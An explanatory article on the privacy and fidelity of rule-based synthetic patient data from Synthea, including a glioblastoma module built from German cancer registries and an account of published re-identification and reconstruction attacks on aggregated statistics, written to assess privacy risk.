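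Current models are much better than those of 2024 and probably make fewer of these mistakes. The final check is still necessary because a wrong probability in a module looks as plausible as a right one. The procedure helps with privacy because a reader can trace each state to a source. A general-purpose language model can do this work from public text, but if a developer pasted case notes into the prompt, details of those patients could end up in the rules.

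Appenzeller and colleagues built their module for glioblastoma, a brain tumour, using statistics computed from a patient dataset, the only kind of source that requires access to confidential records. The same program runs their module and the standard ones, and the output has the same format, but the assurance that Synthea uses no patient data applies only to the standard modules.

### Why the records reveal no more than the rules

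When a developer does compute rules from patient data, the case for privacy has two premises and a conclusion.

1. The rules are the only thing that the generator receives from the patients.
2. Everything else it uses, above all the random numbers, has no connection with the patients.
3. The synthetic records can therefore reveal no more about the patients than the rules do.

To see why the conclusion follows, suppose that an attacker has the rules but not the published records. The attacker can run the generator at home and produce records of exactly the same kind. Anything that the published records could teach about Anna, the attacker could learn from the home-made ones. The published records are therefore of no additional use to someone who has the rules. In information theory this is the data-processing inequality:

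I(patients; records) ≤ I(patients; rules)

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Synthetic records reveal no more than the rules that generated them, however many the publisher generates. Someone with a million synthetic patients from the gallstone module could estimate its eight numbers very precisely, but the module contains no other numbers to recover. A small file may reveal less than the rules, because a rare event may never occur in it.

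Synthea generates its random numbers from a seed, a starting number that determines the whole sequence. The exported record of Mitchell808 Stoltenberg489, a synthetic patient, includes his seed. In principle, anyone with the same version, settings and seed can regenerate his record, which would confirm that nothing else went into it.

The first premise can fail unnoticed if, as a precaution, a registry filters out synthetic patients who look too much like real ones or publishes similarity scores, because both steps use the real records again. The same problem arises if the registry starts each simulation from a real patient's age and district instead of drawing them from population totals.

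In *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to infer hidden diagnoses of patients in MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, from several synthetic datasets. The attack had an F1 score of 0.571 on data from Synthea's standard modules, 0.737 to 0.874 on data from five neural generators trained on MIMIC-III, and 0.952 on resampled real records. Synthea had never used these patients' records, so its score reflects general patterns rather than leakage.

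The same argument applies to a neural generator. The network's weights are learned from patient records, but its random numbers are unrelated to the patients, so the synthetic records can reveal no more about them than the weights do. However, the weights can contain whole patient records, so this limit may offer no protection.

The rules may therefore still be unsafe, but they are all a publisher has to examine, and they are easier to examine than a trained model's weights. The gallstone module has eight numbers, whereas Dar and colleagues' standard X-ray model had 171 million weights. A doctor can understand "Surgery 70%", but nobody could assess what a single weight means. The publisher can also delete or round a suspicious rule before release and know exactly what has changed.

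For this check, the reviewer needs the rule file and the number of patients behind each probability in it. The file contains only the percentages, and a probability of 100% may be based on 5,000 patients or one. Only someone with access to the original data can supply the patient counts.

### What hand-written rules leave out

Rules written without patient data reveal very little about anyone, but they also miss much of what happens to real patients. In *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019) calculated four standard measures of healthcare quality for about 1.2 million synthetic residents of Massachusetts and compared them with the published rates. The second row covers COPD, a chronic lung disease.

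| Measure | Synthetic Massachusetts | Real Massachusetts | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 50 to 75 screened for bowel cancer | 68.7% | 77.3% | 69.8% |
| Deaths within 30 days of admission for COPD | 0.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Complications after hip or knee replacement | 0% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| High blood pressure brought under control | 0% | 74.5% | 69.7% |

The blood pressure result is the most striking, because treatment succeeded for none of the 241,311 patients. Only 207 synthetic patients had a joint replacement, but the absence of complications is still unlikely to be due to chance. At the real rate of 2.9%, the probability of no complications among 207 patients is 0.971²⁰⁷, or about 0.2%. The COPD figure rises to 4.7% if the calculation includes every admission of a patient with the disease.

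Chen, Chun and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because the modules follow clinical guidelines, which describe how care should go, while quality measures count the cases where care departs from them. Synthea did well on bowel cancer screening because a screening rate is a single probability that a developer can write into a module. Mendelevitch and Lesh (2021), in *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data*, make the same criticism about surgical complications and rare conditions, although their company sells a neural generator. Such data do not put patients with complications at risk of exposure, because they contain no similar patients.

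Synthea had 38 modules at the time, and later versions may have corrected these errors. Wagner and Blacketer (2024), in *Evaluating Synthea*, compared about 1.16 million synthetic Californians from a later version with official statistics. They treated a standardized difference under 8% as very close. The average difference across counties was 3.6% for coronary heart disease and 8.9% for high blood pressure, and Synthea tended to produce too few cases. The match was poor for the oldest age group (117%) and for hospital admissions in 2020 (34%).

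These results are better, but they mostly concern how common a single disease or characteristic is, the kind of number developers take from published tables. Synthea's own developers found bigger problems when they looked at type 2 diabetes in more detail. Their synthetic patients had the wrong age at diagnosis, rates of accompanying diseases and survival, according to *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data* (2020).

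Synthea can also simulate the wrong population. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration and the Veterans Health Administration held a competition to predict the course of COVID-19 in veterans, using Synthea data. Prasanna, Jing and colleagues (2023) compared these data with the records of about 72,000 real veterans in *Synthetic Health Data Can Augment Community Research Efforts*. Women made up 49% of the synthetic patients but only 5% of the veterans. About 0.1% of the synthetic patients had spent time in hospital, compared with 21% of the veterans. A developer can correct the share of women by changing the starting population, but the hospital stays depend on the rules. CorGAN, a GAN trained on veterans' records, matched both figures closely, but it also produced 2,200 synthetic veterans under ten.

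### Missing correlations

For research, the most important information lost is which conditions occur together. Suppose 10% of a population has depression and 20% has chronic back pain. If no rule connects the two, about 2% of the synthetic patients will have both. If the real figure is 5%, a researcher using the synthetic data will see the correct rate for each condition but wrongly conclude that the two are unrelated.

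*Synthetic datasets for open software development in rare disease research* (2024) describes three rare-disease datasets built from public statistics. It reports as a limitation that the datasets leave out some of the relationships between those statistics, such as the one between a patient's race and state of residence.

Chen, Wu and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of diagnoses in MIMIC-III and in each synthetic dataset, then combined the differences into one score, where 0 would be a perfect match. Synthea scored 47.3, no better than the 46.9 of a baseline that drew each diagnosis independently at its real frequency, and so had no built-in correlations. The neural generator CorGAN did better, at 22.2, but MedGAN, another GAN, did worse, at 120.9.

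A rule can also make a connection too strong. In the real data, the odds of having diabetes were about 3.4 times as high for patients with high blood pressure as for those without it. In Synthea's data they were 36 times as high.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Synthea, whose standard modules simulate the general population, not intensive-care patients in Boston. Synthea's data still contained some useful connections between diagnoses. Chen, Wu and colleagues trained classifiers to predict one diagnosis from a patient's others and tested them on real patients. Training on Synthea's data instead of real data lowered the AUC by 0.149, compared with 0.287 for the independent baseline and 0.063 for MedGAN.

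Prasanna and colleagues report that the important risk factors in the synthetic data largely overlapped with those in the real data and agreed with the literature. For Synthea, this is weak evidence that the data are useful, because its developers built the modules from the literature. The data contain only the connections that somebody wrote into the rules or that follow from them, so even a perfect match with the literature would not help a researcher looking for unknown risk factors. The competition's models also scored better on synthetic than on real data, probably because patients generated from written rules are easier to predict.

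None of this matters much for common uses of Synthea such as testing hospital software or teaching students. Rule-based patients also suit experiments where the developer wants to know how the data was generated. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses 23,072 of them, with 20.6 million recorded events, to test models of patient histories. Kramer and colleagues add that a neural generator can only imitate the care in its training data, whereas a developer can change Synthea's rules to see what would happen under different care. They cite a study of how insurance coverage affects breast cancer survival.

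To add the missing correlations, a developer has to make probabilities depend on more characteristics at once. Published tables rarely break a disease down by more than two or three characteristics, so the developer needs patient records to calculate the remaining probabilities. Each yes-or-no characteristic also doubles the number of patient groups, so ten of them produce 1,024 groups. In a dataset of 1,000 patients, many of those groups would contain one person or nobody.

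## Rules extracted from a cancer registry

Appenzeller and colleagues wrote a program that reads cancer registry reports and produces a finished Synthea module. They automated this because writing a module by hand takes so much effort that rare diseases tend to lack one. They tested the program on glioblastoma, the most common malignant brain tumour in adults, which affects about 2 people in 100,000 each year.

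### The registry data

German law requires hospitals to report cancer diagnoses and treatments to a regional registry, which adds deaths from civil records. The CanConnect project linked such reports with diagnostic data from three hospitals. *Spielt KI für uns eine Rolle?* (Hartz, 2025) lists it among six AI projects funded by the German health ministry. The project's main aim was to find biomarkers, and the synthetic patients were secondary.

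The rules come from the records of 1,441 glioblastoma patients in the registries of Bremen, Lower Saxony and North Rhine-Westphalia. Each patient has one record with sex, tumour site, operations, drug treatment, radiotherapy and, if known, death. Because of the project's data protection requirements, the records give age only in five-year groups, the date of diagnosis only as a year, and every later date as a number of days since diagnosis.

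The age groups are coarse enough to hide real differences. In *Explainable histomorphology-based survival prediction of glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype*, Redlich, Feuerhake and colleagues (2026) studied 720 patients from the same project and found a median age of 67.5 at all three hospitals, because 67.5 is the midpoint of one age group. The day counts are much more precise. A record still shows, for example, that a patient started radiotherapy 34 days after diagnosis.

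The program needs full dates because it reads the standard format in which German hospitals report cancer cases. Appenzeller and colleagues therefore made up the missing parts. For each patient, they drew a random age within the age group and a random day within the year of diagnosis, calculated a date of birth from these, and added the day counts to get the other dates. As a result, the rules can contain real intervals between treatments but not real birthdays.

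### From reports to rules

The program first arranges each patient's events in order. Here is the record of an invented patient, Emil, who is in his late sixties.

| Days since diagnosis | Event | Does the program use it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Diagnosis, tumour in the temporal lobe | Yes |
| 6 | Operation | Yes |
| 34 | Radiotherapy starts | Yes |
| 76 | Radiotherapy ends | Yes |
| 104 | Chemotherapy starts | Yes |
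| 240 | Second operation | No |
| 270 | Chemotherapy ends | Yes |
| 330 | Death | Yes |

The program ignores Emil's second operation because it keeps only the first treatment of each type. A synthetic patient can have at most one operation, one drug treatment and one course of radiotherapy, which leaves only 16 possible orders of treatment, including no treatment. Appenzeller and colleagues made this simplification because the real treatment histories varied so much that the calculation would have become unmanageable. Researchers therefore cannot use the synthetic data to study repeat operations or a second line of chemotherapy.

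Next, the program goes through the remaining events in pairs. Emil's record shows an operation 6 days after diagnosis, radiotherapy 28 days after the operation, chemotherapy 28 days after the end of radiotherapy, and death 60 days after the end of chemotherapy. The program collects these pairs from all patients, separately for men and women, and calculates five kinds of rule.

| What the rule decides | What the program calculates from the records | Form in the module |
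|---|---|---|
| Tumour site | Share of patients of each sex with a tumour at that site | Probability |
| Age at diagnosis | Mean and standard deviation for each sex | Gaussian distribution |
| Next event | How often each event follows the current one | Probability |
| Wait between treatments | Minimum and maximum | Uniform distribution |
| Time until death | Mean | Exponential distribution |

If 150 of 200 men with a temporal-lobe tumour had a certain operation as their next event, the rule would give that operation a probability of 75%. Synthea accepts only the three distributions for random delays, so the program has to use them even when they fit the data poorly.

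The uniform distribution is the crudest, since it makes every wait between its limits equally likely. If most patients wait about four weeks for radiotherapy but one waits 200 days, a range that extends to 200 days would give many synthetic patients waits of several months. It isn't clear whether this happens, because Appenzeller and colleagues describe the limits as the minimum and maximum "averaged over all occurrences" without explaining what they averaged, and they did not compare the synthetic waits with the real ones.

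A co-author, Birnstill (2025), made one of the exponential rules public in the forum post *Minimize number of modules used to facilitate debugging of own module*. The rule covers the time from the diagnosis of a temporal-lobe tumour directly to death, with a mean of 331 days. The mean fully determines an exponential distribution, so under this rule half of these patients die within 229 days and 11% live longer than two years.

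Finally, the program assembles the rules into a module. A synthetic patient moves from the start to a diagnosis, then through up to three treatments, and then to death or the end of the module. The finished module has 418 states, partly because the program treats different drugs with the same active ingredient as different treatments. Appenzeller and colleagues suggest having experts review the rules, but acknowledge that reviewing a module this large would need special software.

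### The privacy check

To avoid rules based on very few patients, Appenzeller and colleagues required k-anonymity with k = 10. They considered the most critical groups to be the combinations of sex, tumour site and whether the patient had died, so each of these had to contain at least ten patients. They then removed all patients with tumours at the rarest sites, which were the ventricles, cerebellum, brain stem and spinal cord. The smallest remaining group had 14 patients (k = 14).

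Including death in the groups gives some extra protection. At the invented HIV clinic, k-anonymity failed to protect Boris because every man in his group had hepatitis C. Here, if some patients of a given sex and tumour site have died and others have not, there must be at least 14 of each, so someone who knows only a patient's sex and tumour site can't be certain whether that patient has died.

Appenzeller and colleagues argue that this check, the coarse ages and the relative dates prevent anyone from using the rules to draw conclusions about individual patients. They did not test this claim with an attack, and they give no formal guarantee such as differential privacy. Their check also did not cover treatments or waiting times, which the rules describe. Appenzeller had worked with stronger methods before. In *Privacy and Utility of Private Synthetic Data for Medical Data Analyses*, Appenzeller,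 Leitner and colleagues (2022) wrote that k-anonymity has "non-negligible weaknesses" and tested three differentially private generators on heart-rate data.

That question doesn't arise for a second module in the same software repository, which covers several types of cancer. Appenzeller and colleagues built it from national figures on how often each cancer occurs, so they needed no individual records, but the module contains no treatments or survival times.

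### How closely the synthetic patients match the real ones

To test the glioblastoma module, Appenzeller and colleagues removed Synthea's standard modules, generated about 100,000 synthetic patients and compared them with the registry data.

About 60% of the registry patients were men, compared with 52% of the synthetic ones. The rules give the share of men's tumours that occur in each part of the brain, but not how much more often men get glioblastoma than women, which can't be calculated from a dataset of only glioblastoma patients. The synthetic sex ratio therefore depends on Synthea's starting population, which by default represents Massachusetts.

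Most tumour sites were about as common in the synthetic data as in the registry. The largest difference was for C71.9, the code for an unspecified part of the brain, which was 2 to 3 percentage points too common. Appenzeller and colleagues do not explain this, but they report that results differed only slightly by sex. The higher share of women is therefore an unlikely cause, because C71.9 would have to be at least 25 points more common in women than in men to produce such a difference.

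The privacy check may be responsible. According to Synthea's manual, if the probabilities of several branches add up to less than 100%, the last branch listed gets the remainder. Suppose the four removed sites had accounted for 2 to 3% of the patients, or about 30 to 40 people, and the program still divided by the original total. The remaining probabilities would then add up to 97 or 98%. With the spinal cord removed, C71.9 would be last in numerical order and get the missing 2 to 3%. This is only a guess, but anyone could check it by adding up the probabilities in the published module.

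Average ages at diagnosis were 2.5% to 12.5% too low, depending on the tumour site. For an average age of 65, that is about 1.6 to 8 years. The program calculates one age distribution for all men and another for all women, so it ignores age differences between tumour sites. This helps to explain why the error varies, but it can't be the only problem, because on its own it would make the ages too high for some sites, and they were too low for all of them.

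Appenzeller and colleagues attribute the low ages to skewness. Most glioblastoma patients are fairly old, but a few are very young and pull the real mean below the real median. A Gaussian distribution is symmetrical, so its median equals its mean. Skewness can therefore explain the lower median in the paper's plots, but not a lower mean, because the program sets the mean of the distribution to the mean of the real data.

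The mean is more likely lower because Synthea stops each simulation at the present day. Suppose men's age at diagnosis has a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of 12. A synthetic man who is 60 today gets a diagnosis only if the program draws an age below 60. This happens 37% of the time, with an average age at diagnosis of about 52. Men who would have been diagnosed later never appear in the data as patients. Appenzeller and colleagues found that the age distribution of the Massachusetts population had a negligible effect on their results, but the cut-off would affect any population that includes living people.

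Survival times after diagnosis were similar in the real and synthetic datasets. Depending on the tumour site, between 2% and 7.5% of the real survival times were outliers, compared with 4.2% to 7.2% of the synthetic ones. One would expect the exponential rules to produce a narrower range, because an exponential distribution has 4.8% outliers by the usual box-plot definition, whatever its mean. It therefore can't reproduce a site where unusually long survival is rarer or more common than that.

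Two months before the paper appeared, Birnstill asked Synthea's developers for help because the longest survival times in the synthetic data were too short for the means in the rules. He suspected that other modules were interfering. Deleting the standard modules does not fully rule this out, because some modules are built into Synthea's code and still run, as a developer explained in an earlier discussion, *Is it possible to run Synthea only using custom made modules?* The cut-off at the present day could also be the cause, since a patient diagnosed last year can't yet have survived for three years. The paper does not mention the problem, so it is unclear whether Birnstill solved it.

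The survival times in the rules also differ from true survival times, because registries lose track of some patients. Appenzeller and colleagues kept incomplete records so that the synthetic data would have similar gaps. Researchers therefore have to correct for missing deaths in the synthetic data, as they would with real registry data.

### Age and survival

Comparing one property at a time can't show whether the properties are correctly related to each other. Among Redlich and colleagues' 720 patients, those who died within 180 days had a median age of 72.5, and those who lived for at least 360 days had a median age of 62.5. The extraction program never relates age to treatment or survival, so two synthetic women aged 40 and 80 with the same tumour site and treatment have the same life expectancy after diagnosis. A researcher who used these data to study age as a risk factor would probably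 conclude that it has little effect.

Separate survival times for each age group would conflict with the privacy check, which requires at least ten patients per group. Dividing the 14 patients in the smallest group into two age groups would leave one with at most seven.

A neural generator can learn such relationships without anyone specifying them. Fraunhofer SCAI's *Prüfung der Validität komplexer Analysen mit synthetisierten Krebsregisterdaten* describes a project that uses one on the same disease. The project combines variational autoencoders with a network of statistical dependencies, trains them on German registry data, and tests whether the synthetic patients reproduce the results of a published glioblastoma study. Researchers could then prepare their analysis on the synthetic patients and have the registry run it on the real data. The registry would still have to check the generator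 for memorization.

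## How aggregated rules can still reveal a patient

A minimum group size, like the ten patients that Appenzeller and colleagues required, prevents the most obvious leak from a rule file, which is a probability calculated from one person's record. An attacker can still do arithmetic with the published numbers, and the result can describe a single patient even when each of those numbers covers dozens.

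### Working back to one person

Suppose a hospital publishes a rule that 98.77% of the patients in some group had an operation, and adds that this was 80 patients. Dividing 80 by 0.9877 gives 81.0, so the group has 81 members and exactly one did not have the operation. The rule isolates that patient even though 80 and 81 are both far above any usual threshold for group size. Atzori, Bonchi and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity Preserving Pattern Discovery*, use almost the same numbers to show that a large group does not make a rule safe. They point out that more accurate rules can be more dangerous, because they have fewer exceptions.

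A probability can sometimes reveal the size of a group even when no count is published. A transition probability of 0.0714 is 1/14 to four decimal places. It could also be 2/28 or 3/42, but if the group has at most 900 patients, its size must be a multiple of 14. An attacker who knows that the group has fewer than 28 patients can conclude that it has 14 and that one of them took this path. If the publisher had rounded the probability to 7%, it would also fit one patient in 15, or two in 27 or 29.

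Overlapping tables are another source of leaks. If one table reports that 12 of a registry's 240 patients have HIV, and another reports that 11 of its 239 patients under 85 do, then the registry has one patient aged 85 or over, and that patient has HIV. Updates to a rule leak information in the same way. Suppose a rule gives a mean survival of 300 days for a group of 14 patients, and a new version, with one more patient, gives 320 days. The new patient survived for 15 × 320 − 14 × 300 = 600 days.

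Extreme values can reveal a patient's data without any calculation. If a rule draws the wait for radiotherapy from a range of 12 to 200 days, and the developer took these limits directly from the data, at least one patient waited exactly 200 days. The maximum is an individual patient's value even if the group has 14,000 members.

None of these numbers is attached to a name, so an attacker usually needs to link an exception to other information to do harm with it. For example, a neighbour who knows that an 86-year-old is in the registry learns her HIV status from the two tables. However, a neighbour who already knows that Anna had no operation learns nothing more about her from the first rule.

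### Rules that are safe only one at a time

Atzori and colleagues give an example of such a connection. In one rule, 1,053 of the 1,054 people aged 27 in a certain ZIP code are from the United States. In another, 758 of the 759 Christians among them are. Each rule has one exception, and because the Christians are part of the larger group, both exceptions must be the same person. Anyone who knows a 27-year-old foreigner in that ZIP code can therefore infer that the person is Christian. The same calculation would work with a diagnosis in place of religion.

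They call a set of published counts an inference channel if it allows someone to calculate that a combination of attributes applies to at least one person but fewer than k. The calculation can involve many counts. In one of their examples, a database has 12 people and three yes-or-no attributes, c, d and e:

| People with | Count |
|---|---|
| any values (everyone) | 12 |
| c | 9 |
| d | 10 |
| e | 11 |
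| c and d | 9 |
| c and e | 9 |
| d and e | 10 |
| c, d and e | 9 |

A reader can calculate how many people have none of the three attributes by starting with everyone, subtracting the people with each attribute, adding back those with each pair because they were subtracted twice, and subtracting those with all three. This gives 12 − 9 − 10 − 11 + 9 + 9 + 10 − 9 = 1. Although every published count is at least 9, the counts can be combined to identify a group of one person.

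A publisher can search for such channels by computer. The simplest program repeats this calculation for each combination of attributes paired with each smaller combination within it. If the publisher releases all combinations of ten attributes, the program does 58,025 calculations. Even a complete search misses some leaks, because the published counts can also determine counts that the publisher withheld.

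The threshold therefore has to apply to everything a reader can calculate, not only to what the publisher prints. In a Synthea module, every patient who reaches a state has to leave it through one of its branches, so a publisher can catch the case of the 81 patients by checking the number of patients in each branch. The branch with one patient would fail, and the publisher would have to delete it and recalculate the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%. If the other branch kept its probability of 98.77%, the missing 1.23% would still correspond to 1 patient in 81.

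No threshold of this kind protects Boris, because everyone in his group has the same quasi-identifiers and also has hepatitis C. A rule with a probability of 100% reveals the same fact about every patient it covers, even if there are 14 of them.

### Many accurate counts

The examples so far depend on numbers that happen to expose a patient. *Revealing information while preserving privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) proves more generally that anyone who gets accurate enough answers to enough counting questions can reconstruct almost the whole database.

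Suppose that, of three patients, exactly one of the first two has depression, exactly one of the last two does, and both the first and third do. Each count covers two people, but together they show that only the second patient does not have depression.

The general version allows for inaccurate answers. Suppose a database holds a secret yes or no for each of n patients, and answers questions about how many patients in a given group have a yes, with an error of at most E. The attacker asks about every possible group, then finds any list of n values that agrees with all the answers to within E. The patients whose true value is yes but who have a no on this list form one of those groups. Its true count is the size of the group, and its count on the list is zero. Both are within E of the database's answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same limit applies to patients with the opposite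 error, so the attacker is wrong about at most 4E patients in total. If there are 1,000 patients and every answer is off by up to 5, the attacker gets at least 980 of them right.

An attacker can't ask about every group of patients, since 1,000 patients form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups. But Dinur and Nissim showed that the attack also works with random groups if the errors in the answers are much smaller than the square root of the number of patients, or about 32 for 1,000 patients. The number of groups needed grows only slightly faster than the number of patients. This discovery led directly to the definition of differential privacy, according to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*.

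A rule file covers only the groups that the developer chose, defined by attributes such as sex and tumour site, so an attacker can't use it to ask about arbitrary groups of people. This makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher, 2023) cites later theoretical work that extended the attack to groups defined by combinations of attributes.

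### Finding a person in an average

An attacker can work out whether somebody took part in a study by combining a very large number of weak clues. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed this for genetic data. Genetic studies often measure hundreds of thousands of markers, places in the genome where people commonly differ. Many published only the frequency of each variant among their participants, partly to keep individual genomes private.

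Suppose half of all copies of a marker in the population are variant A, and Anna has two copies of A. If she is one of 100 participants in a study, her presence raises the expected frequency of A in the study from 50% to 50.5%. Chance differences between samples of 100 people are about 3.5 percentage points, seven times as large, so this marker alone provides almost no evidence of whether she took part. But when the results are averaged over 10,000 independent markers of this kind, the chance differences shrink to about 0.035 points, while the shift caused by her presence stays at 0.5 points, about 14 times as large.

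For each marker, Homer and colleagues calculate

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

where Y is the person's own frequency of the variant (0, 0.5 or 1), P is the frequency in a reference population, and M is the frequency in the mixture. D is positive if the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. They average D over all markers and test whether the result is reliably above zero.

In simulations, 25,000 markers were enough to detect a person who contributed less than 1% of the DNA in a mixture, with a false-alarm rate below one in a million. Homer and colleagues then mixed real DNA in the laboratory. In mixtures of more than 40 people, some with over 200, they identified every contributor with no false positives. In mixtures of two people, the test also flagged the contributors' parents and children, so an attacker could use a relative's DNA instead of the target's. Laboratory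 measurements add noise, so detecting a person in a DNA mixture is harder than detecting them from published frequencies.

The attacker needs the genome of the target or a close relative, and a reference population with similar ancestry. The attack also requires many more statistics than people. In the example with Anna, the strength of the signal depends on the ratio of markers to participants. With half as many markers as participants, the shift would be about as large as the noise. A module with a few hundred probabilities calculated from more than a thousand patients is therefore a poor target for this attack, at least for typical patients.

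### Fewer statistics than people

Releasing only a few statistics can still expose unusual patients. *DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) tested this on US census data. Each sample contained at least 454 people from a single census block, and the researchers calculated one exact count for every four people. They chose the counts at random from the kinds of table that the Census Bureau publishes, such as sex by age for each race. The attacker tried to find out whether a given person was listed as Hispanic. The researchers had replaced the true answers with coin flips, so the attacker could learn only from the counts, not from general patterns.

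The attack, also called DeSIA, first checks whether the counts allow only one answer. If one table lists two women in their eighties and another lists two Hispanic women in their eighties, then both must be Hispanic. For more complicated combinations, a program looks for a complete dataset that agrees with all the counts, then for another matching dataset in which the target has the opposite value. If there is none, the attacker knows the answer for certain. If both values are possible, the attack trains a classifier on the counts from 20,000 simulated datasets that include the target, much like an attack with shadow models.

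DeSIA had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.59 to 0.64 for attacks that try to reconstruct the whole dataset. The result is more worrying for the most exposed people, with a true positive rate of 0.14 at a false positive rate of 0.001. In a group of 1,000 Hispanic and 1,000 non-Hispanic people, the attacker could label 141 as Hispanic and be wrong about only one. Excluding the people whose answer was certain from the first stage, the true positive rate was still 0.06. A version of the attack for membership inference had an AUC of 0.85 and a true positive rate of 0.10 at the same false positive rate.

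The attacker in this experiment knows the size of the dataset, the target's age, sex and race, and that nobody else in the dataset has the same combination. They also have the records of similar people, which in this case came from the same census block. Few neighbours or employers would have such records, although another hospital or an insurer might.

The choice of counts also helped the attacker. Tables that divide a few hundred people by sex, age and race must contain many counts of one or two, and Mao and colleagues did not remove them. The attack was less successful on a second dataset, where each count involved at most two attributes. The experiment shows that publishing only a few statistics does not by itself protect people, but it does not measure how much risk would remain if the publisher enforced a minimum group size.

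### Rules that a program has learned

Researchers have also studied leakage from models made of readable rules, which are closer to a Synthea module than census tables are. In *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) reconstruct training data from decision trees and rule lists. These models often include the number of training records behind each rule. Here is one of their examples, with medical labels added. A program learned the rules from five patients with three yes-or-no attributes.

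| Rule | Prediction | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| If the patient smokes and has diabetes | complications | 2 |
| Otherwise, if the patient is over 65 | no complications | 2 |
| Otherwise | complications | 1 |

The two patients behind the first rule smoke and have diabetes. Only their age group is unknown, which leaves two possibilities for each. The two behind the second rule are over 65. They can't both smoke and have diabetes, or the first rule would have applied to them, so each has three possible combinations of the other attributes. The last patient is not over 65 and also has three possible combinations. This means 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 datasets fit the rules, compared with 8⁵ = 32,768 without them. Measured in bits, the rules remove 55% of the uncertainty about the patients' attributes.

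Ferry and colleagues use the remaining uncertainty to compare models. They found that, at the same accuracy, the best possible rule lists and trees were often smaller and leaked less than those built by the usual greedy method, which adds one condition at a time without looking ahead. Each unnecessary condition narrows down what the training records could be without improving the predictions. The uncertainty measure is an average, so a model that scores well could still describe one patient exactly.

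Henkys, Heilmann and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Privacy Aspects of Learned Knowledge Bases*, examined another kind of learned rule, in which general rules are combined with more specific rules for the exceptions. In a medical dataset, an exception may apply to very few patients, and its conditions describe what is unusual about them. Henkys and colleagues warn that if someone can restore parts of the original data from such rules, patients may face a practical and legal risk of re-identification. They developed methods to find and remove these leaks. In a conference abstract, they report that the methods prevented privacy breaches on synthetic and real data and made predictions moderately worse, but they give no figures for either claim.

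### How much of this works in practice?

Golob and colleagues cite a warning by Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer that reconstruction is often harder in practice than the theory implies. One reason is that a publisher decides which groups to describe and can round the numbers, whereas Dinur and Nissim's attacker can ask about any group and gets consistently accurate answers. Mao and colleagues note that many different datasets usually fit the same statistics, and that perfect reconstruction is rare even from the very large number of statistics the Census Bureau releases. An attacker who does reconstruct a record still has to find out whose it is.

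The objection is a convincing reply to the claim that published statistics always reveal the whole database, but a weaker reason to consider a particular patient safe. Thousands of datasets may fit the published numbers, but if Anna has alcohol dependence in all of them, the attacker doesn't need to know which one is real. DeSIA's first stage looks for these cases, and it outperformed full reconstruction partly because it did not try to recover everyone.

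### When the synthetic records are enough

A registry might keep its rules secret and publish only synthetic patients. Whether this helps depends mostly on how many it publishes.

Suppose the rules come from 1,400 real patients, 14 of whom (1%) belong to one group. One of those 14 took an unusual path, so the rule gives that path a probability of 1/14, or 7.14%. In a file of 1,000 synthetic patients, the path would be missing about half the time. In a file of 100,000, about 1,000 synthetic patients would belong to the group and about 71 would take the path. An attacker could then estimate the probability at between 5.5% and 8.7%, which is consistent with one patient in a group of 12 to 18. To distinguish 1/14 reliably from 1/15, the attacker would need about 45,000 synthetic patients in this group, or 4.5 million in the whole file.

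The limits of a waiting time become visible much sooner. If 1,000 synthetic patients have waits drawn evenly from 12 to 200 days, the longest will typically be within a day of the true maximum. If a rule has the same minimum and maximum because it comes from one patient, every synthetic patient on that path has exactly that patient's wait, and a handful of them are enough to reveal it.

Annamalai and colleagues confirmed that the size of the synthetic file matters, using a reconstruction attack that needs only synthetic records. Their attacker knows the quasi-identifiers of everyone in the original data and wants to learn one yes-or-no attribute. The attacker counts how often that attribute occurs with various combinations of quasi-identifiers in the synthetic file. A program then assigns values to the real people so as to reproduce these counts as closely as possible. As in the DeSIA experiment,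 the researchers randomized the target's true value so that a correct guess had to come from that person's own record.

Annamalai and colleagues chose targets at random from people with unique quasi-identifiers, not only from outliers. The attack was correct in up to 94.8% of cases, against 50% for guessing. Producing more synthetic records with the same generator made the data more useful but also made the attack far more effective, because the counts came closer to those in the real data. A privacy test on a small sample can therefore badly underestimate the risk of a large release.

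One attack on synthetic data targeted neural and statistical generators, not rule-based ones like Synthea. But the attack doesn't depend on copied records. It needs only accurate statistics about small combinations of attributes, which a rule-based generator can also supply if its rules are detailed enough. If no rule connects age to treatment, however, generating more synthetic patients will not reveal how many older patients had surgery.

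### The glioblastoma module

Appenzeller and colleagues published the glioblastoma module, so attackers don't need to estimate any of it. Their privacy check covered only sex, tumour site and death, not the treatments and waiting times that make up most of the module. The following argument is based on their description of the method, not on a demonstrated attack.

Suppose Emil, the invented patient in the previous section, was the only man in the registry to receive a particular combination of drugs. The check would not notice, because it does not count patients by drug. The extraction program considers drugs given at the same time together and calculates men's rules separately, so every rule for men that involves Emil's combination would come from his record alone:

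| Rule in the module | Value | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Wait from the end of radiotherapy to these drugs | 28 to 28 days | Emil's own wait |
| Duration of the drug treatment | 166 to 166 days | Emil's own treatment time |
| Next event after the drugs | death, 100% | Emil's own outcome |
| Mean time from the drugs to death | 60 days | Emil's own survival |

The module does not include the number of patients behind a rule, but the equal limits and the 100% would make it fairly obvious that this rule comes from only one. A former employer who knew from Emil's sick leave when his chemotherapy began and ended could look for a treatment that lasted 166 days and read off the drugs. Because hospitals have to report their cases, the employer could also be fairly sure that Emil was in the data if he was treated at one of the three hospitals in the right years.

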